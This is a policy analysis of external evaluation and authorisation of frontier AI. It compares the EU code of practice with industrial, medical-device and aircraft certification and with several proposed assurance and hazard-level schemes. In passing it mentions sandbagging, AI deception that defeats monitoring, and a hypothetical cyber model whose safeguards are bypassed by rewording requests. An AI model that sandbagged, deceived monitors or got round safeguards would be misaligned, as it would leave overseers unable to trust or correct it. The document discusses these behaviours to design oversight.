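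The final code reduces the first draft's reference to authorisation to one item in the list of things a safety framework must describe. Under Measure 1.1, a developer sets out "whether and, if so, by what process input from external actors, including governments, influences" its decisions to proceed. Such input is separate from the results of outside evaluations. A developer that gives governments and expert panels no part in the decision need only say so. One that has promised to obtain a government's approval must describe the arrangement, but the code does not require developers to make that promise.

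The model report must describe how the company made its decision and whether input from evaluators or other outside parties informed it. The second draft also required the company to state where it disagreed with its assessors. The final wording makes it easier for the company to write that it "considered" a warning without explaining why it rejected it.

The AI Office also gets the evidence late. A developer must send the model report by the time of release, but the Office can allow a delay of 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer then sends an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding but can leave out the test results and the evaluators' own reports. The Office could therefore learn on launch day that outside evaluators had informed the decision, but have to wait three weeks to read their findings. The safety framework arrives earlier,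 normally at least about a week before release, but it describes the company's tiers, not how the model performed.

The code scales with risk mainly in the documentation it requires. Its principle of proportionality calls for scrutiny to match the systemic risk, "in particular the level of detail in documentation and reporting". The depth of access and the length of testing should also suit the risk. But the need for an outside evaluator depends on whether a risk is new compared with an earlier model, not on the risk tier. A model that barely qualifies as posing systemic risk and one close to enabling mass casualties both get an evaluator, who cannot delay the release of either model.

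### What the Commission can do

The code's legal force comes from the AI Act. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model above the compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have such capabilities. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

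The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not the developer has signed the code. Article 56, which requires measures to be proportionate to the risks, governs only the content of codes of practice. It gave the drafters a reason to set stricter measures for dangerous models, but did not require them to choose authorisation for the most dangerous.

Three articles of the AI Act cover enforcement. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that an evaluation can include access to source code, and that a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer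 to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Article 93, like any power to order a model off the market, leaves the developer free to release first. Suppose the coding company launches its model without an outside evaluation for loss of control. The AI Office reads the model report, doubts the explanation and sends questions, which the company takes a few weeks to answer. The Office then appoints experts, who test the model, and the Commission eventually orders it off the market. Customers have been using the model throughout, and would have continued indefinitely if the AI Office had been too busy to read the report.

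A withdrawal order also comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can remove its own copy and stop distributing the model but cannot retrieve the copies on other people's computers. This is probably the strongest practical argument for involving outsiders before release, and it applies most to models with open parameters.

The powers can still affect a launch in advance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A cautious legal department may well want to resolve the AI Office's doubts before release, even though no rule requires the company to wait.

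The European Commission's own powers are subject to proportionality in the second sense, as a limit on public authorities. In an implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026, the Commission committed to specifying the technical means and conditions of access when it evaluates a model, partly to "ensure proportionality". The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rest of the regulation, which covers the selection of experts, companies' right to respond to preliminary findings, access to the file and time limits. These protections are reasonable for companies facing large fines, but they mean a contested withdrawal is unlikely to be quick.

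### The first months of enforcement

By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many signatories build smaller models to which the safety and security chapter does not apply.

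Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but it is less certain whether they need external evaluators. The Commission describes the involvement of such evaluators as "set out in" that article and specified in the code. This reading is generous because the article requires evaluations without requiring an outsider to carry them out. A company that has not signed could argue that excellent internal testing is enough, and a dispute over this point would show how much of Appendix 3.5 is voluntary.

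The European Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had already been holding technical talks with developers, which it calls the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and it intended to intensify them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates the formal questions that followed to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mätzler, the questions were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

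Among other subjects, the requests covered the access developers gave external evaluators and what developers did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The question about recommendations may be important because the code no longer obliges a developer to answer its evaluators' objections. A developer that expects the Commission to ask about those objections later still has a reason to write down its answers at the time.

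Mondaq reports that a separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from over 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information does not mean it has found a breach.

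The questions became more specific in November, after widely reported safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Act was built for this kind of follow-up.

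Uuk also describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others that asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The criticism fits the code well, because the developer identifies the risks, sets the tiers, runs the similarity test and chooses the evaluator. An AI Office that can't verify these steps depends heavily on the developer's honesty. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office's other scientific help includes the Act's panel of 60 independent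 experts, but they work part-time and cannot repeat every developer's tests.

Official guidance has so far focused on the evaluators. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, records general support, questions and concerns, and suggestions on how to score financial and management independence. The Office describes its views as provisional. A public score would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultancy as an independent laboratory, but strict scoring could shrink the already small pool of evaluators and lead more developers to claim the exemption for failing to find one.

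The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives the clearest guidance on proportionality, but it interprets a different part of the code, the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws on proportionality and on *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect. These principles can conflict, since a small company will cite proportionality to justify a lighter arrangement and a regulator can cite *effet utile* to reject one that has no practical effect. The same method could be useful for outside testing, where much depends on what is "appropriate". The code's glossary defines that word as "suitable and necessary", which closely follows the first two steps of the legal test for proportionality.

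The AI Office has taken an interest in deeper access. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations and cited Charnock and colleagues' proposal for employee-like access as an example. The questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, how long they should stay, what they may publish and on what grounds a developer may redact their reports. The listed questions do not cover whether an embedded evaluator should be able to delay a release.

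## How medical devices, industrial controls and aircraft scale independent review

Under the European code, each AI developer defines its own risk tiers and picks its own evaluator, and the evaluator can't hold up a release. Older safety rules leave less to the company. The rules for emergency shutdown systems specify how independent a firm's assessor has to be, and a firm needs a regulator's permission to sell a new type of heart valve. These older rules have been in use for decades and have sometimes failed, most disastrously with the Boeing 737 MAX.

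### Safety integrity levels for industrial controls

Some safety equipment is rarely needed. A system that closes a valve when a fuel tank is nearly full may have to act only once every two years, but if it has failed unnoticed by then, the tank overflows. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and programmable safety systems of this kind. Each safety function, such as closing that valve, has one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

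If a function is needed less than once a year, its level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often, its level depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The failure bands below come from Lundteigen (2026), *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text. The levels of independence come from IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, and Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* describes the same levels in the 2010 edition.

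| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for frequent or continuous use | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Independent department or organisation |
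| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed. An independent department is separate from the departments doing the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. A large company's in-house unit can sometimes qualify as an independent organisation, while a small company may have to hire an outsider even to find an independent person.

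Where the table gives two options, the more independent one suits designs that are new, complex or unlike anything the company has built before. Under the IEC draft, a company that chooses less independence than the table recommends should write down its reasons.

Suppose a manufacturer designs the overfill system for tanks that each come close to overflowing once every two years. The risk analysis allows one overflow per tank in 400 years, so the system may fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act. This failure probability of 0.5% falls within SIL 2. If the manufacturer has built many similar systems, an engineer with no part in the project could assess this one. If it is the company's first system with wireless sensors, a separate department should assess it.

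Suppose the tank stands beside a school, and the analysis allows only one overflow in 10,000 years. The system must fail on no more than one in 5,000 occasions, which is SIL 3. An independent colleague is no longer enough, and the assessor has to come from a separate department, or from a separate organisation if the design is novel.

These figures are meaningful because valves fail often enough to leave records. If a valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and staff test it every year, each fault goes undetected for about six months, so the valve is out of action 0.5% of the time. If maintenance records later show a fault every 33 years, the figure rises to 1.5%, and the valve performs only at SIL 1. Lundteigen describes the usual responses as testing more often or replacing the equipment. Testing every four months would bring the figure back to 0.5% but would not make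 the valve more reliable.

The safety integrity level (SIL) depends on a risk analysis, which the company often carries out or commissions itself, and on a limit on acceptable risk, which either an authority or the company may set. An optimistic analysis can therefore lead to too low a level and a less independent assessor. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), US government guidance based partly on IEC 61508, proposes an early assessment that lists any levels without adequate justification. It recommends this assessment for SIL 2 and highly recommends it for SIL 3, the top level in its scheme, but makes no recommendation for SIL 1. A dangerous machine wrongly assigned SIL 1 by its maker could therefore miss the assessment meant to catch that error.

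IEC requires assessors to be more independent at higher levels, but at every level it gives them access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. This differs from the proposals for AI that reserve full access for the most serious cases. Full access is also easier to grant for industrial equipment, because a fuel tank's overfill system, unlike an AI model, can't be stolen by copying a file.

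An assessment must take place before the hazard is present, in this case before fuel enters the tank. The assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. According to Nunns in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, rejection calls for urgent correction and a new assessment. The recommendation is not a legal veto, but Lundteigen notes that many industries must prove to authorities that their systems are safe, or else lose access to the market or stop operating. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing for an assessment and another one or two days on the visit and interviews.

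Companies that install and run safety systems in the process industries often use a related standard, IEC 61511. Like IEC 61508, it uses SILs, but Nunns, who works for the engineering company ABB, points out that it does not make the assessor's independence depend on them. IEC 61508 does, and companies using it often discover late in a project that their assessor is not independent enough, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in saying so, but the problem is plausible when the required independence changes from one level to the next.

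The next edition will cover independence at greater length. A draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has separate tables for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

### Medical devices and the comparison with an older product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts types of medical device into three classes. A device's class depends on its intended use and on how much control the FDA needs to be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. Manufacturers look up their device's class in the federal regulations, which cover about 1,700 types. The classes have no failure rates attached.

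| Class | Examples | Usual route to market | FDA's target for a decision | Standard review fee, fiscal year 2026 | Approximate yearly volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Elastic bandages, tongue depressors | Exempt from review; the maker registers and lists the device | None | None | Not applicable |
| II | Infusion pumps | 510(k) clearance | 95% within 90 days | $26,067 | 3,000 clearances |
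| III | Replacement heart valves | Premarket approval | 90% within 180 days, or 320 if an advisory panel meets | $579,272 | A few dozen new devices |

The targets come from an agreement between the FDA and the industry, which runs until September 2027. They exclude time the FDA spends waiting for a manufacturer's answers, so the total wait is often longer. Small companies pay about a quarter of the normal fee but have to meet the same standard of evidence.

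Clearance and approval are both forms of authorisation, but they require manufacturers to prove different things. For premarket approval, a manufacturer must show that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. For clearance under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

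The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. An infusion pump with a larger screen would probably pass, but one with software that chooses the dose might not, because it raises questions that never came up for a pump set by a nurse.

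Comparing a new device with a predicate saves reviewers a great deal of work. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours for a review leading to approval and 20 hours for a 510(k) review. The hours are out of date, but the gap shows how heavily a 510(k) review relies on the predicate being safe.

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, criticised this dependence in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a study the FDA had requested. It concluded that clearance generally did not establish whether a device was safe and effective. Many chains of comparison led back to devices from before 1976, when Congress introduced the system, and nobody had systematically assessed those devices. The institute advised the FDA to replace the process rather than repair it, although it did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe. The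 FDA replied that the 510(k) process should be kept, but said it was open to ideas for improvement.

The FDA's position was reasonable, since full trials for 3,000 devices a year would delay many useful products that differ little from their predecessors, but small differences add up over successive clearances. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed against each other, was cleared for the American market without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed repeat operations. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's line of predicates through 95 earlier devices. The EU code's "similarly safe" test could let small differences between AI models add up in the same way.

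The FDA had correctly placed these hips in class III, but for decades they didn't get the review meant for that class. A transitional rule let older types of device in class III use clearance until the agency formally demanded premarket approval, which it didn't do for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

A new type of device with no suitable predicate automatically goes into class III, the strictest class, and the manufacturer must either seek approval or persuade the FDA to put it in a lower one. A misjudged new device is therefore more likely to get too much review than too little. If the FDA later finds that it has misjudged a familiar type, it can reclassify the whole type. It can also order recalls of individual products that threaten serious harm.

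### Delegated findings in aircraft certification

An American manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for every new airliner design. Engineers sort the possible failures inside the aircraft into tiers by their effects, and the worse the effects, the rarer the failure has to be.

FAA guidance allows a "major" failure, which significantly increases the crew's workload, about once in 100,000 flight-hours. It allows a "hazardous" failure, which may seriously injure or kill a few people on board, at most once in 10 million hours, and a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion. Koessler and colleagues cite this last limit in their work on AI risk thresholds. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody can observe this rate for a new design. Engineers calculate it from component data and an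 analysis of how the components could fail together.

Software has no such component data, and the industry handles it differently. DO-178C, a software standard that the FAA accepts, sets 71 objectives for developing software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 30 of them require independent checking. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it sets 26 objectives, 2 of which require independent checking. The checker can be a colleague of the person who did the work.

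The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to verify every detail of an airliner, and federal law lets it delegate this work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. The FAA chooses which findings to make itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated about a third of Boeing's certification plans at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

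MCAS, new flight-control software on the MAX, could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, a design in which one failed sensor could cause it would not have met FAA guidance.

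The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, examined this assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator but had not simulated the faulty sensor reading that would set off MCAS. In the crashes, such readings also triggered several alarms, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

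Delegation made the mistake harder to catch. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to independently assess Boeing's certification work on it. The inspector general later concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator cannot sensibly decide which findings to keep rather than delegate if it knows little about them beyond the manufacturer's classification.

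The delegates also worked under pressure from their employer. The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. Defenders of delegation can fairly reply that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than any government inspector could, and that the FAA had used delegates for decades while flying became much safer. But the engineers' knowledge helps the regulator only if they are free to report bad news.

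After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA now approves each employee a manufacturer selects as a delegate and assigns FAA safety advisers to the delegates. A company faces civil penalties if its managers interfere with delegates' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that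 feature. This last change addresses the error in the MCAS classification most directly, because it involves the FAA before anyone relies on the classification.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed intended use. A company can sell the same model as a tutor, a programmer and a laboratory assistant, and customers will find uses that the company never considered. The overfill system, by contrast, only has to close a valve, and two infusion pumps can be equivalent because both deliver measured doses. Reviewers could examine one use of an AI model at a time, but the permission would then cover only a small part of what people do with it.

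Failure data are missing too. Engineers can count how often valves stick, but there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. Unlike valve failures, many of the gravest AI risks involve people who deliberately look for ways around the safeguards, so a failure rate measured on ordinary users is a poor guide to those risks. According to IEC, the IEC 61508 series leaves malicious action to other standards, apart from some requirements during hazard and risk analysis.

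Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. Training data specify an AI system's behaviour only implicitly, engineers cannot review its code in the usual way, and it may act unpredictably in situations that its training did not cover. The next edition clarifies how AI relates to the standard's scope. These provisions concern AI as a component of safety equipment, not the release of a chatbot, but chatbots are hard to specify and check in much the same ways.

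A lack of failure rates does not rule out scaling independent review to risk. Lundteigen notes that failure probabilities do not capture every type of fault, and that the SIL also determines how strict the requirements for software and working methods are. DO-178C sets the number of independent checks without estimating how often the software will fail. The IEC draft has a second independence table, for stages such as hazard analysis and operation, based only on consequences. The minimum requirement ranges from an independent person for minor injury to an independent organisation for "very many people killed".

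AI regulators could copy that second table today, but a table based on the worst conceivable outcome would put almost every advanced model in the top tier, because almost any of them could contribute to many deaths in some imaginable chain of events. To distinguish between models, a regulator needs evidence that a particular route to disaster is realistic, such as a test showing that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Capability thresholds can provide a rough version of this.

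Novelty is easier to use as a trigger. The FDA puts unfamiliar devices in its top class until someone shows they belong in a lower one, and IEC 61508 favours a more independent assessor for unfamiliar designs. An AI rule could similarly require an outside organisation to review any model with a materially new capability, and relax the requirement once evaluators understand that capability. This would be expensive at the frontier, where most models are released because they have new capabilities. A 180-day review would also last longer than the gap between many developers' releases, so regulators would need faster methods or have to accept long delays.

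The history of MCAS suggests that outsiders should check a product's risk tier before they test it. Boeing's delegates could do careful work on a system classified as "major" and still apply too weak a standard. Similarly, an AI evaluator could competently run every test for a developer's second tier when the model belongs in the fourth. Sammarco and Fries's early assessment would be a useful template for AI if it also covered models in the lowest tier and if the reviewer's independence did not depend on the tier the developer had declared.

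## Proposed hazard and assurance levels for AI

An outsider can check a model's risk tier only against a common scale, and AI developers currently write their own. Three proposals, none of which has become law, would supply part of what is missing. In 2023, a group of researchers suggested standard rules for releasing a model after its risk has been assessed, perhaps with a government licence. A paper from January 2026 grades audits by how much they can establish. A framework from November 2026 would have US federal agencies grade the models, much as they already grade nuclear sites.

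### Deployment rules and licences

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for "frontier AI models", which they defined as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such dangers included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition includes "could" because a duty to look for dangerous capabilities has to apply before anyone has found them. They suggested initially identifying such models by a very large amount of training compute, which is close to what the AI Act later adopted. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

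They singled out these models because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond the reach of safeguards. A government can deal with each problem more easily before a model is released than afterwards.

Under the proposed standards, a developer would assess what dangerous things a model can do and how well people can control it. Outside experts would examine the risks independently. A standard protocol would then translate the assessed risk into a deployment rule:

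- At the low end, the developer could release the model without restriction.
- In between, it could release the model with safeguards, such as extra training that makes the model more likely to avoid risky instructions. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might suit many models.
- At the high end, it could not release the model at all.

If new information about the model's capabilities came to light after release, the developer would repeat the assessment and update the safeguards.

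This goes further than the EU code, under which the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. But a protocol still needs someone to enforce it. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary certification would be enough and described two stronger options. A supervisory authority could identify and punish developers that broke the standards, or the government could license the deployment, and potentially the development, of frontier models.

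A supervisory authority would have to find a fault itself, possibly after the launch. A deployment licence is a form of authorisation, so the developer must wait for approval before launching the model. A development licence would require that approval before training. This would spare a company the cost of training a model it may never be allowed to sell, but the authority would have to judge the model before it existed, from little more than its planned size and safeguards.

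Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing only as an option and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. The paper's many authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim.

### Expert surveys from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues ran an early survey asking experts which safety measures they favoured. According to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, it dealt broadly with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), not with specific systemic risks. It also collected only ratings, so readers can't tell why respondents favoured one measure over another.

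The later survey, of 76 experts in 2024, also asked for reasons. It found strong support for third-party audits before deployment, but this is limited evidence about authorisation. The survey described an audit as providing "a judgement — or input to a judgement" on a model's safety, so experts could agree whether they wanted a government verdict or a consultant's advice.

Another item, closer to the question of who may stop a release, described limits on risk or capability set by a third party that would trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that such limits would be effective, compared with 62% to 87% for audits. Support seems to have been weaker for binding outside limits than for audits, though a majority backed them for every risk.

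The sample was unbalanced, with about 31 of the 76 respondents from academia, 30 from non-profit organisations and only six from industry. The researchers chose people for their recognised contributions to the field. The lead author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The results also rest on the assumptions that the law would require each measure, developers would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Opponents of licensing mostly doubt the last assumption, so the results do little to address their objection.

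### Levels of assurance

Even a careful audit cannot rule out much if the auditors have only three weeks and a customer's access to the model. Readers of the audit report need to know this, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in their paper on frontier AI auditing. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can still miss |
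|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; test results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
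| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

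Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They include the model's probabilities for each word in the black-box access of AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues class these as grey-box access.

The biggest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one on sale, and look for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in tests than it can. They also interview staff to find out whether the company follows its written procedures. They could then report that the company had followed its own release procedure for a particular launch.

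At AAL-3, auditors work continuously, reviewing training runs, launches and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. At AAL-4, they assume that a well-resourced company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took part of this idea from arms control and suggest that governments may one day need such audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would become feasible in 2027 at the earliest, and only if companies and governments invested heavily. Even AAL-1 typically takes more time than the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

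The scheme would cover developers whose systems perform at a level no more than a year behind the best available. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and an old conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. Private auditors, commercial or non-profit, would carry out the reviews. As in IEC 61508, they would have to be more independent at higher levels. At AAL-1 they would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 they would also need accreditation and income from several sources, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay them.

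The audits would not directly determine whether a company could release a model. The company's board and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and the public would see a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will give companies a reason to take part. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body that oversees US accounting firms.

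### Why assurance levels do not measure danger

Hazard levels measure how dangerous a model is, and assurance levels measure how rigorously it has been checked. They are easy to confuse because both run from low to high and would appear in reports about the same products.

A system with a lower assurance level can be far more dangerous than one with a higher level. Auditors could spend years on a program that only corrects spelling, inspect every computer it runs on and reach AAL-4, which would mean they were almost certain that it was harmless. A model that can design a pathogen would have a lower assurance level if it had only had a three-week audit, even if that audit found nothing wrong.

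Brundage and colleagues note that an audit with a high assurance level could in principle conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who saw "AAL-3" in an advertisement and took it for a safety rating would be badly misled.

Brundage and colleagues connect the levels to risk by suggesting deeper audits for risks that people are more concerned about and for companies with strong incentives to cut corners. But they give no rule for which level of assurance a given danger requires. IEC 61508 has such a rule for how independent assessors must be. An AI version of that rule would also need a hazard scale.

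### The federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes hazard and assurance levels for AI. The short document names no author, sponsor or bill, and sets out principles rather than the text of a law. It appeared while Congress was considering several other plans. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that bipartisan proposals for independent audits and pre-deployment evaluations had yet to become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on the safety of frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

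The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. The framework does not specify how many levels there would be or when the six months would start.

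One of the proposal's two models is the Department of Energy's system, which sorts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident could seriously affect people beyond the site at a category 1 facility, people across the site at a category 2 facility, and only people close to the material at a category 3 facility. The category depends largely on the type and amount of radioactive material the facility holds.

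The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses four biosafety levels. Students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, while researchers who study Ebola work at level 4, in pressurised suits or with sealed cabinets. A biosafety level describes the laboratory's precautions, which scientists choose based on how dangerous the microbe is and what they plan to do with it.

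An AI scale would need a way to sort models by danger and a list of precautions for each level. The precautions might include better protection against theft, identity checks on customers, or a limit on what the model can do without a person's approval. Sorting the models is harder than listing precautions, because nobody can measure a capability as directly as they can weigh plutonium. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it days later, after an engineer has given it better tools.

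Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, an idea taken from the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether a model's safeguards matched its hazard level. The examiners would be government staff. The legislative outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same month would instead give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

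The framework is much less clear on what examiners could do about a mismatch. They would "identify and address" national security risks, but it does not mention permission to release a model or a power to delay a launch. It also keeps examiners out of "business decisions", and a company could argue that a launch date is one.

The scope of the penalties is similarly vague. A company that knowingly conceals serious risks, recklessly disregards warning signs or misrepresents its systems could face civil liability and penalties for the resulting harm. But this provision appears in the part on AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where models would also need independent testing before deployment. The introduction says companies that hide known risks will face consequences, without limiting this to defence. A bill would have to specify whether the penalties cover ordinary commercial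 chatbots.

### One cyber model under three proposals

A developer has built a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Without its safeguards, the model takes over a simulated hospital network in 14 of 20 attempts. The version for customers succeeds in one of 20 attempts in the developer's own tests, a rate at which the developer's safety framework permits release. The company wants to launch in eight weeks, and its engineers already use the model internally. An outside tester then gets the customer version to succeed in nine of 20 attempts just by rewording the requests.

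| | 2023 protocol with a deployment licence | Assurance levels | Federal hazard scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outsiders examine the model | Before release | When the audit starts, and again after major changes | While the developer is building it |
| What they compare it with | The standard protocol | The company's policies, regulations and industry best practice | The safeguards for its hazard level |
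| Who can stop the launch | The licensing authority | The company | The company, unless a law gives examiners this power |
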